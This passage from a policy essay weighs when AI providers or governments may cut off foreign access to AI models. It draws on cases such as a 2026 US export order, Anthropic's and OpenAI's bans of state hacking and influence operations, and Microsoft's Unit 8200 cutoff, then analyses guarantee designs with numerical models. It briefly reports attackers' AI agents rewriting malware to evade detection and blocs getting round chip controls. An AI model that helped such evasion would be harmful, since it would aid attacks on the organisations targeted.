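Many Europeans thought the order proved that Washington would use its control of AI against them. The French MP Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a kill switch. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology can be cut off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a significant step towards normalising cutoffs of foreign services. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said more cautiously that the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty" (quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank).

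Reiners argued in October that the order was instead a knee-jerk response to a reported jailbreak, and that the administration had used the only tool it had available. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, Reiners argued, it had ways to do so without shutting down the services of its own most profitable companies.

Christakis supported this reading by tracing the sequence of events. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, from Americans as well as foreigners, and gave it about ninety minutes. When that failed, they needed a law they could use the same day. Emergency economic powers would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad, and a law on defence production is better suited to ordering goods than to recalling them. Export controls were fast but apply only to foreigners, as in the 1990s, when Washington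 restricted exports of strong encryption and left Americans free to use it. Christakis still criticised the order because it denied the models to a French engineer who protects hospitals but did not cover an American criminal.

The order fits the description of a clumsy safety measure better than that of coercion. Washington asked no foreign government for anything in return for lifting it, and it is hard to coerce someone without a demand. Slight evidence for coercion is that the order did treat American and foreign organisations differently in its last few days, when some American ones had Mythos 5 back and foreign ones still had to wait.

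A third possibility is that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government later asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which makes it less likely that hurting Anthropic was the only motive.

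A foreign recipient has reason to worry under any of these explanations. No user abroad had given cause for the cutoff, so for them it was wrongful. If export law is the quickest tool, foreigners will be the first to lose access whenever Washington becomes alarmed about a model, even if the alarm has nothing to do with them. The motive matters more for the remedy, because a better procedure might prevent a hasty mistake but would do less to prevent a deliberate cutoff.

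### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. This case is much closer to the dispute over fishing rights, because Washington objected to the warrant and nobody had accused Khan of misusing his email.

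It is still unclear who disconnected Khan. Chavez recounted that Microsoft told the British Parliament the court had made the decision, but later corrected this testimony. By then, reporting had indicated that the company warned the court that it would lose the service entirely unless it cut Khan off. If so, a sanction on one person put the whole court's email at risk, although Microsoft had no quarrel with the court and presumably wanted to keep it as a customer.

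The pressure didn't achieve its apparent aim, since the court kept the warrant in force through 2025. Khan reportedly moved to a Swiss email provider, and later that year the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Email is easy to replace, but the court might have found the same pressure harder to resist if it had lost an AI model that translated its evidence and searched its archive.

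### Fuel for Tarapur

A supplier and a recipient may disagree mainly about whether the recipient gave cause for a cutoff, as the United States and India did. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India accepted inspections there and agreed to use only American fuel. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which used American heavy water. India said the test was a peaceful explosion and so did not breach its promises.

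Washington kept supplying Tarapur at first, with delays. In 1978 Congress passed a law ending nuclear exports, after a grace period, to countries that did not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India refused the inspections, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down two shipments, but President Carter overrode it. The House voted to block him, but the Senate allowed the shipments by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

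An American official could reasonably call this cutoff justified, since India had used foreign help to build a bomb. An Indian official could reasonably reply that India had kept every term that applied to Tarapur, and that the United States had changed the conditions 15 years into the agreement. A future guarantee of access to AI could lead to the same dispute if a recipient did something alarming with technology from a different supplier.

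The cutoff achieved little for the United States. India did not open its other sites to full inspection, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The United States also had a reason to want someone to supply Tarapur, because India had suggested that if American deliveries stopped, it would be free to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. The French deal kept the inspections going. A provider that ends access may therefore release the recipient from the promises the provider most wants kept.

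### Misuse that providers caught

Companies routinely close accounts for misuse, and since 2024 the larger AI developers have published some of the cases. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers, who it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state, were using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations with very little human help. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. A small number of the intrusions had already succeeded.

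The group's method spread despite the ban. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every type of attacker the company investigated had adopted it. Anyone can now download free tools that reproduce much of the software the group built.

The same report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. When security software detected their malware,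 their AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected.

All of this happened before Anthropic banned the group. The ban had some value because it denied the group Claude for its next intrusion, but it could not return any of the mailboxes the group had already taken. Anthropic's account does not include the date the case began or where the group went afterwards.

The hackers in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the government's June order left available. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, the two models the order withdrew. This suggests that the most capable model is not always the one used to cause harm. But Fable 5 was three days old at the time, and officials were trying to prevent harm before it happened.

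In one OpenAI case, a refusal and a ban seem to have changed very little. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the police had launched the campaign anyway, without OpenAI's model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the wider effort seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese models, that ran on the operators' own machines. OpenAI banned the account, but the ban could not stop the operators from using those models.

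Users also come back after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, an influence operation probably from Russia. It used ChatGPT to write instructions for generating videos, apparently to paste into other companies' models. In June 2026 OpenAI banned another group of accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and wrote posts against US data centres (OpenAI, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign*, 2026). Almost any recent model can write such posts, so a ban like this delays the operator by a few hours or days.

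Cutoffs work best when the provider acts early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial system for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, before the system went into operation (Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026)). The builder may have finished the system with another model.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The largest of these cases involved a government customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The system had been running since 2022 and held millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

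Microsoft opened an inquiry and announced on 25 September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story. It said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The rest of the ministry kept its services, including protection against cyberattack. This was roughly the kind of narrow penalty that supporters of graded sanctions recommend, and Microsoft imposed it on a close ally of the United States.

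The cutoff came about three years late, however. Microsoft had promised not to read its customers' stored data, and it learned of the misuse from journalists. A review it published in May 2025 had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, weeks before the cutoff, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

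| User | How long the misuse ran | What the cutoff stopped | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored hackers | Start unknown; ten days from detection to the end of the inquiry | Further attacks through the banned accounts | Unknown; other attackers adopted the method |
| Russian-linked espionage group | Unknown; disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | Use of Claude to run attacks and rewrite malware | Unknown |
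| User linked to Chinese police | Unknown | Editing of reports; the model had already refused to plan the campaign | The campaign apparently went ahead without the model |
| Builder of a surveillance system for the Gulf | Caught before the system operated | Further building with Claude | Unknown |
| Unit 8200 | About three years | Some storage and AI services | Reportedly moved its data before the cutoff |

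The companies closed only particular accounts or services, and none of these cutoffs affected a hospital or a tax office. This supports the view that a provider can respond to misuse without cutting off a whole country, at least when it hosts the service.

The cases are also a poor guide to whether the threat of a cutoff deters misuse. The Russian group had no guarantee of access to lose and could try to open another account under another name. A state that had closed its own AI programme and built its public services on a foreign model would have far more to lose, and might behave better. No provider has yet cut off such a state for misuse, so there is no direct evidence either way.

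Attackers can also use an innocent customer's access. In one criminal case in Anthropic's report, hackers stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An intelligence service could do the same to a hospital. Closing the hospital's account would stop the attack, but it would also stop the hospital work that relied on it, even though the hospital's only fault was guarding its key badly.

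### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are too few to show reliably how often cutoffs go wrong. For example, Rozenshtein described the June order as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model, so there has been one such order in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared. If such orders arrive at random at a steady rate, one in four years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from one every 160 years to more than one a year. The rate is surely not steady, because it depends on who is in office and how frightening the latest model is.

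The public record also leaves out threats that worked. Chavez described the case of MBaer, a Swiss bank that the US Treasury proposed to cut off from the American financial system in February 2026. The day after the proposal, the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. Similarly, if a recipient of AI access gave up its fishing rights after a private threat, there would be no cutoff to count. Commerce's letters to companies are private too, and the public learned of the June letter the same day because Anthropic announced it.

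Nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (Nimmo 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). That would be about 80% of the total if there were 50 such networks, but only about 10% if there were 400. In the earlier invented example, where misuse gained the recipient 30 and access was worth 100, the threat of a cutoff would deter misuse at an 80% detection rate but not at 10%. Unit 8200's three years on Microsoft's cloud suggest that the lower rate is at least possible for a careful state customer whose data the provider cannot see.

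Anthropic wrote that it had picked its most notable and novel cases, so the typical case is probably less striking. A company may also prefer to publish cases in which it looks vigilant, and the developers judge for themselves what counts as misuse. Some customers must have lost accounts by mistake, but there is no comparable list of them.

### Falling back on open weights

A cutoff prevents only what the user can't do with the next best model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In October, the research group Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

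These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a cutoff can hold up an attack. Let L be the lag and a the time since closed models first acquired the skill that the attack needs. An open-weight model will have the skill after a further

L − a

months, or has it already if a is greater than L. Suppose closed models learned to break into a certain type of pump controller two months ago. With a lag of six and a half months, cutting off the intelligence service delays its attack on the water utility by about four and a half months. If they learned it last year, the cutoff delays nothing, apart from the time the service needs to set up a different model. The technique in Amazon's report was of this older kind, since Kimi K2.7 could already do the same thing.

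A delay of four and a half months helps only if somebody warns the neighbour. The neighbour could then replace its controllers, or at least take them off the internet, and the provider could help by telling it which flaws the service had asked about.

The estimate relies on benchmarks, which measure set tasks. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on these tests may still be worse at a long intrusion into a real network. The estimate also leaves out that a small state may lack the chips to run a large model. If open-weight models fell further behind closed ones, cutoffs would matter more.

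Open weights also reduce the harm from a wrongful cutoff. A hospital that loses its hosted model can install an open model that is about three months behind, if it has the chips and the staff. The two estimates suggest that a cutoff sets a hacker back further than a doctor, as one would want, but the comparison is shaky because Raschka and Epoch AI measured different things in different months. The hospital's own security staff would also be set back six or seven months. The hospital would probably take longer to switch than a spy, who can start using a new model immediately, because it has to test the model on patients' records first.

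For both of them, a free model works like the minimum access protected in a system of graded penalties, except that nobody negotiated it and it can be used for hacking as well as medicine. It therefore weakens a threat to cut off access, whether the threat is made over fishing rights or to deter misuse.

When users move to their own copy of a model, the provider also stops seeing what they do with it. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Japan's prime minister because somebody involved was still using ChatGPT to edit documents about it. A provider that suspects an account belongs to an intelligence service might therefore do better to watch it for a week and warn the targets before closing it, although the service could keep misusing the model during that time.

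## Whether one rule can satisfy both sides

There have been too few cutoffs to estimate how often a rule would fail either side. A simple numerical model, using made-up numbers, can still illustrate how rarely the rule would have to fail for both sides to sign.

### What each side would accept

Access is worth 100 a year to the recipient, and its outside option, an AI programme of its own, would bring it 70. A wrongful cutoff costs it 200, more than a year's access, because hospitals and tax offices stop working while they look for a substitute. If w is the yearly chance of a wrongful cutoff, the recipient accepts only if

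100 − 200w ≥ 70

which means that w can be at most 0.15.

The provider gains 20 a year from the agreement, through fees and the recipient's restraint. There is a 5% chance each year that the recipient misuses the AI and does 1,000 of harm, an average of 50 a year if nobody intervenes. If the rule stops a share s of that harm, the provider accepts only if

20 − 50(1 − s) ≥ 0

so s must be at least 0.6.

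| Rule | Yearly chance of wrongful cutoff (w) | Share of harm stopped (s) | Value to recipient (needs 70) | Value to provider (needs 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider decides alone | 25% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| Irrevocable access | 0% | 0% | 100 | −30 |
| Fast neutral body | 5% | 65% | 90 | 2.5 |
| Slow neutral body | 3% | 40% | 94 | −10 |

Only the fast neutral body satisfies both sides. The slow one makes fewer mistakes, but the intelligence service can keep using the model while the judges deliberate. The fast body narrowly satisfies the provider, which would refuse if the body stopped 59% of the harm instead of 65%.

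A different price could add the slow body to the rules both sides would accept. Under it, the recipient is 24 better off than with its own programme and the provider is 10 short, so both would sign if the recipient paid between 10 and 24 more a year. No price would make both sides accept the rule under which the provider decides alone, because the recipient is 20 short and the provider has only 10 to spare.

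The model assumes that the provider gives harm to the neighbour the same weight as harm to itself. If the provider gave harm to the neighbour 40% of that weight or less, it would be willing to grant irrevocable access, and the neighbour would bear the risk. Extra payments to the provider don't help the neighbour.

### How much danger each rule can bear

If one act of misuse does 5,000 of harm instead of 1,000, the average harm is 250 a year and s must reach 0.92, which none of the four rules achieves. A higher price doesn't help, because under the fast neutral body the provider is 67.5 short and the recipient has only 20 to spare.

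More generally, the provider accepts if

s ≥ 1 − B / (m × H)

where B is its yearly gain, m the yearly chance of misuse and H the harm from one act. With B at 20 and m at 5%, each rule has a limit to the harm it can bear.

| Harm from one act of misuse | Rules that both sides accept |
|---|---|
| Up to 400 | Irrevocable access, slow neutral body, fast neutral body |
| 400 to about 670 | Slow or fast neutral body |
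| About 670 to 1,140 | Fast neutral body |
| Above 1,140 | None |

Agreement is therefore easier for less dangerous capabilities, and for the least dangerous ones the provider doesn't need the power to cut off access. This is a good reason to split a guarantee by capability instead of looking for one rule that covers everything a model can do.

### Splitting a guarantee by capability

Suppose that ordinary work, such as reading scans and checking tax returns, accounts for 85 of the recipient's 100 and 17 of the provider's 20. Misuse of the abilities needed for this work does 300 of harm, or 15 a year on average. The provider can make access for this work irrevocable and still gain 2 on average. The recipient is guaranteed 85, which is more than its outside option is worth.

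The hacking tools bring the recipient the other 15 and the provider the other 3, and misusing them does 5,000 of harm. Even if the provider can cut off access at will and so prevent 80% of the harm, it loses by supplying the tools unless the chance of misuse is below 0.3% a year. It would probably offer them only to users, such as a water company working under supervision, that it trusts much more than an average government agency.

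Splitting the guarantee by capability fails if the dangerous capabilities are worth too much to the recipient. If hacking tools provided 40 of the recipient's total benefit of 100, the guaranteed part would provide only 60, and the recipient would do better with its own programme. This may well happen because, as Woodward and Rogoyski pointed out, the abilities that justify restrictions are also the ones that allied defenders need. They wanted developers to keep serving cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied states even when general access is curtailed. That would split the guarantee by user as well as by capability. Cyber agencies are the hardest of these users to classify because some are close to intelligence services, and Britain's is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency.

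Providers already treat their most dangerous models differently, but they don't guarantee either part of the rule. In July 2026 the US government was deciding which NATO allies could use the models with the strongest hacking skills, as Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

Someone also has to decide which capabilities are safe enough to guarantee. Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers by their capability, their autonomy, the field they work in, and their purpose and safety record. The most worrying factor would set the tier, so a harmless purpose could not lower it. A tax assistant that worked unattended for long periods and could move money might fall into the most restricted tier even if it couldn't hack anything. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body certify the tiers. A recipient should want independent certification too,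 because a provider that set the tiers alone could reclassify the hospitals' model during a dispute.

The right tier can also change after delivery. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats risk as dependent on context, rating AI protein design as a moderate risk but as a leading concern when the user can also get the molecules made. A capability that looked safe at signing might no longer be safe once the recipient built a laboratory. The irrevocable part should therefore include only abilities that would do limited harm even in the hands of a well-equipped state.

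The provider also needs a way to keep the two parts separate. If it hands over plain weights, the recipient can cheaply remove any trained refusal to help with hacking. The model must therefore lack hacking skill, which is hard to separate from the ordinary coding ability that a tax office needs. Dennis and colleagues warned that access without the capabilities most relevant to national security might be hard to arrange and of limited benefit. They suggested starting with narrow applications in health care, farming and public services, which raise fewer of these problems.

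### Paying for half the loss

The agreement could make the provider pay the recipient 100 for each wrongful cutoff, which is half the recipient's loss. The recipient would then accept up to a 30% yearly risk of a wrongful cutoff. It would even let the provider decide alone, because that arrangement's value to the recipient would rise from 50 to 75. But the provider would pay an average of 25 a year, turning its gain of 10 into a loss of 15, so the two sides together would be no better off.

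Compensation does more good if it also makes wrongful cutoffs rarer. If the provider still stops 80% of the harm, the agreement is worth 10 − 100w to it, where w is the risk of a wrongful cutoff. The provider therefore breaks even once that risk falls from 25% to 10%, and the recipient would then get 90. However, a provider that fears having to pay compensation may also hesitate to stop real misuse. If it stopped only 70% of the harm, the risk of a wrongful cutoff would have to fall to 5% before it broke even.

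Under the fast neutral body, the same payment would cost the provider 5 a year on average, twice what it gains from the bargain. It would sign only if its wrongful cutoffs became half as common or the recipient agreed to a higher price.

A fallback system reduces the loss from a cutoff instead of moving it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines to run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. If such a system halved the loss, the recipient could let the provider decide alone, and the provider would pay nothing. But the intelligence service could switch to the fallback too, and if that brought s below 60%, the provider would refuse. The fallback might also improve the recipient's outside option, leading it to demand better terms.

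### The designs side by side

Nobody has measured w or s for a real access guarantee. The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence on each design.

| Design | Risk of wrongful cutoff | Speed against misuse | Harm it can stop | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider decides alone, hosted access | High, especially after a change of government | Minutes to days after it notices | High if it notices and wants to act | In use |
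| Plain weights | None for the copy delivered | No response possible | None after delivery | In use |
| Model sealed in the recipient's chips | None if the chips have no hidden switch | Built-in safeguards act at once; no later response | Copying and forbidden training, but little hacking | Years away |
| Graded penalties, provider judges | Medium, though mistakes start small | At once in an emergency, otherwise weeks | Medium; little against one decisive attack | Feasible now for hosted access |
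| Neutral ruling before any cutoff | Low | Probably months to years | Low | Precedents in other treaties, none for AI |
| Short suspension, then a neutral ruling | Low for long cutoffs, higher for short ones | Hours | Medium to high | Needs a new body with judges on call |
| Expiring licences with shared keys | Low if the signatories are independent | Half a licence term on average | Medium | Suitable chips unlikely before mid-2028 |

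Each design in use today fails one side badly. A short suspension followed by a neutral ruling looks like the best compromise, and it is technically possible when the provider hosts the model. But no body exists that both sides trust and that can rule within days.

### Deterrence and hidden intentions

The model sets the chance of misuse at 5% under every rule, but a recipient that expects to lose access may behave better. The slow neutral body would satisfy the provider if the prospect of an eventual ruling lowered the chance of misuse to 3.3%. Irrevocable access would satisfy the provider only if the chance were 2% or less, and there would be no threat of a cutoff to lower it. For an act that does 5,000 of harm, the chance would have to fall to about 1.1% for the fast body to satisfy the provider.

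The model also treats all recipients alike, though some may sign with misuse in mind. Suppose one government in ten plans to misuse the AI and has a 41% chance of doing so each year, while the others have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%. If the provider insists on deciding alone, and half of the honest governments leave as a result, the average among those left rises to about 8%, because the governments planning misuse expect to gain from it and stay. If every honest government left, the average would be 41%. A provider that demands too much control may therefore be left with customers who are, on average, more likely to misuse the AI.

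Inspections and detailed logs could help, because they burden an honest government less than one with something to hide. But they wouldn't deter every government planning misuse, and they might put off honest governments that worry about the provider reading their secrets.

### Disagreement over the odds

Each side decides based on the odds it believes, so an agreement that would benefit both could still fail. Suppose the fast neutral body would allow a wrongful cutoff only 5% of the time, but the recipient remembers June 2026 and expects 20%. The recipient then values the agreement at 60 and refuses. If the provider puts the chance of misuse at 10% instead of 5%, it expects to lose 15 a year and refuses too.

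Satellite navigation shows how expensive such doubts can be. The United States could deny other countries the civilian GPS signal in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, that possibility was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive its own system and China build another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe funded Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States. National pride and industrial policy probably played a part too, but the case suggests that a provider's good record doesn't always reassure a recipient.

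The parties can avoid part of this dilemma by tying cutoffs to facts that both can check. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability in deciding when to relax limits on AI. A fixed date, for example, is easy to verify but may have little to do with the danger. Narrow rules for cutoffs have a similar drawback, since a rule that covered only requests for particular software flaws would miss other kinds of misuse.

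According to the same paper, states that believe strongly in a danger are likely to care less about preserving their sovereignty, as they did when they accepted international nuclear inspections. A recipient that shares the provider's fears might likewise accept closer monitoring. The neutral body could then act faster, and more access guarantees would become possible.

### An outside option that shrinks

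As a recipient grows more dependent on access, it will accept a higher risk of wrongful cutoff. Suppose that after five years its researchers have left and its outside option has fallen from 70 to 40, so that it would now tolerate a 30% yearly risk. The provider could abandon the neutral body and decide cutoffs alone, and the recipient would stay, because 50 a year is still better than 40. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. A recipient that foresees it will want better terms at the start or some way to preserve its outside option.

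Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that tens of millions of dollars a year would let a state test models independently and train people to operate and adapt them. That spending wouldn't preserve a programme able to match the leaders, but the state could switch suppliers or run an open model more quickly.

Long notice would also help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice before a state withdraws from limits on training, partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. By the same reasoning, a recipient that has to rebuild a research programme would need several years' notice. No provider could wait that long to respond to misuse, so long notice makes sense only for withdrawals made for other reasons.

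### When the alternative is a race

The provider's gain of 20 leaves out most of what it might gain by avoiding a race. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model that race in *Part III* of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees. In their model, two blocs have agreed to limit AI, and each can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. Once a bloc detects cheating, it drops the limits too, and both race.

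Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning the race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth nothing. With probability P(doom) the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. P(W | D) is the chance that the bloc that cheats first would win if there were no catastrophe. Neither bloc gains by cheating if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie thought it reasonable to value winning at no more than 1.5 and to put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. They based the risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With a value of 1.5 and a risk of 10%, the agreement is stable if the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56% at the same risk, but rises to 75% if the risk is one in three.

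If the risk is high enough, cheating doesn't pay even for a bloc that is certain to beat its rival. By the condition above, this happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), or one third if winning is worth 1.5. (The appendix gives the threshold as 1/U(W), apparently a misprint.)

Fast detection helps because it keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. Chips that directly enforce the rules make cheating harder but could make successful cheating more rewarding, because a bloc that got around the controls would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted.

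The model assumes the two states are evenly matched, but a leading state may be less willing to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it gains from an equal agreement only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggested that the lagging state could offer concessions to make up the difference, much as a recipient could pay a higher price for access.

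They acknowledged that their model unrealistically assumes defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the limit of 74% would fall to about 68%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, allows for the difference between defeat and catastrophe by giving the loser some spill-over benefits.

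Greater danger makes agreement easier in Aarne and Petrie's model, where the danger comes from racing, but harder in the access model, where it comes from the access itself. A guarantee that trades access for restraint involves both kinds of danger. Suppose misuse does 5,000 of harm, but the recipient's restraint raises the provider's gain from 20 to 100. The provider again needs s to be only 0.6, and the fast neutral body works. This helps only recipients that could race seriously. A small state has little restraint to offer, so it may find it harder to get a guarantee for dangerous capabilities.

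### Freedom to act up to a limit

Economists have studied how much freedom to leave a decision-maker who will later know more but may also be tempted to misuse that freedom. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) considered a person who decides today how far to restrict their own spending tomorrow. Tomorrow they will know how urgent the spending is (θ), but they will also be tempted to save too little, because they will give saving only a fraction β of the weight it deserves.

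If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could allow exactly the spending that each need justified, and there would be no trade-off between commitment and flexibility. If nobody can verify it, the best plan is often to let the person spend freely up to a limit and never beyond it. The limit is the amount the tempted person would choose at a need of θₚ, where

θₚ / β = the average of θ among needs of θₚ or more

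For example, suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 and that β is 0.8. Then θₚ is 1. A tempted person with a need of 1 spends like an untempted person with a need of 1.25, which is the average of all needs between 1 and 1.5. The limit applies in half of cases and is therefore about right for them on average. If β were 0.6, the temptation would be stronger, and the limit would apply about 86% of the time.

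A simple limit is best only if

F(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × f(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards θₚ. Here F(θ) is the probability that the need is θ or less, and f(θ) is its density, or how common needs close to θ are. This holds for almost any distribution if the temptation is weak. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's other results. They showed that the best rule can include "money-burning", a cost to the person that benefits nobody. For an access guarantee, this suggests that a penalty for exceeding a limit might be useful even if the recipient received none of the money.

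The person making the plan is like a provider and a recipient signing an agreement in calm times. The tempted spender is like a later government of the provider, which may have secret evidence of misuse but also wants the fishing rights. By analogy, the provider should be free to impose small restrictions at its own discretion, such as suspending one ministry's account for a week, and the limit on these restrictions should be lower if the temptation is stronger.

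*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) explains how trade agreements combine a limit of this kind with an escape from it. A government can set its tariffs freely below an agreed cap, but to exceed the cap it must conduct a costly investigation and show that imports have injured a domestic industry or are likely to. In 2007, tariffs were below the cap in 54% of sectors worldwide. In Beshkar and Bond's model, the more harm a country's tariffs do to others, the more the agreement should rely on proof from the government instead of leaving it free to choose. Cheaper verification also justifies a lower cap. World Trade Organization data fit the first prediction, since countries with more power over the price of an import tend to have lower caps on it and to use the escape more often.

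This supports letting the provider order a short, narrow suspension on its own but requiring proof before it cuts off a whole country. The provider should have the least discretion over hosted access, because logs make the facts easier to verify. When the recipient runs encrypted weights and keeps the records, the provider may need more freedom to act on incomplete evidence.

The analogy is incomplete because a provider can be tempted to intervene too little as well as too much, while the spender is tempted to spend too much and the government to set its tariffs too high. Limiting what the provider may do alone won't make it act against a valuable customer that harms only outsiders, so the victim would still need the right to complain to the neutral body.
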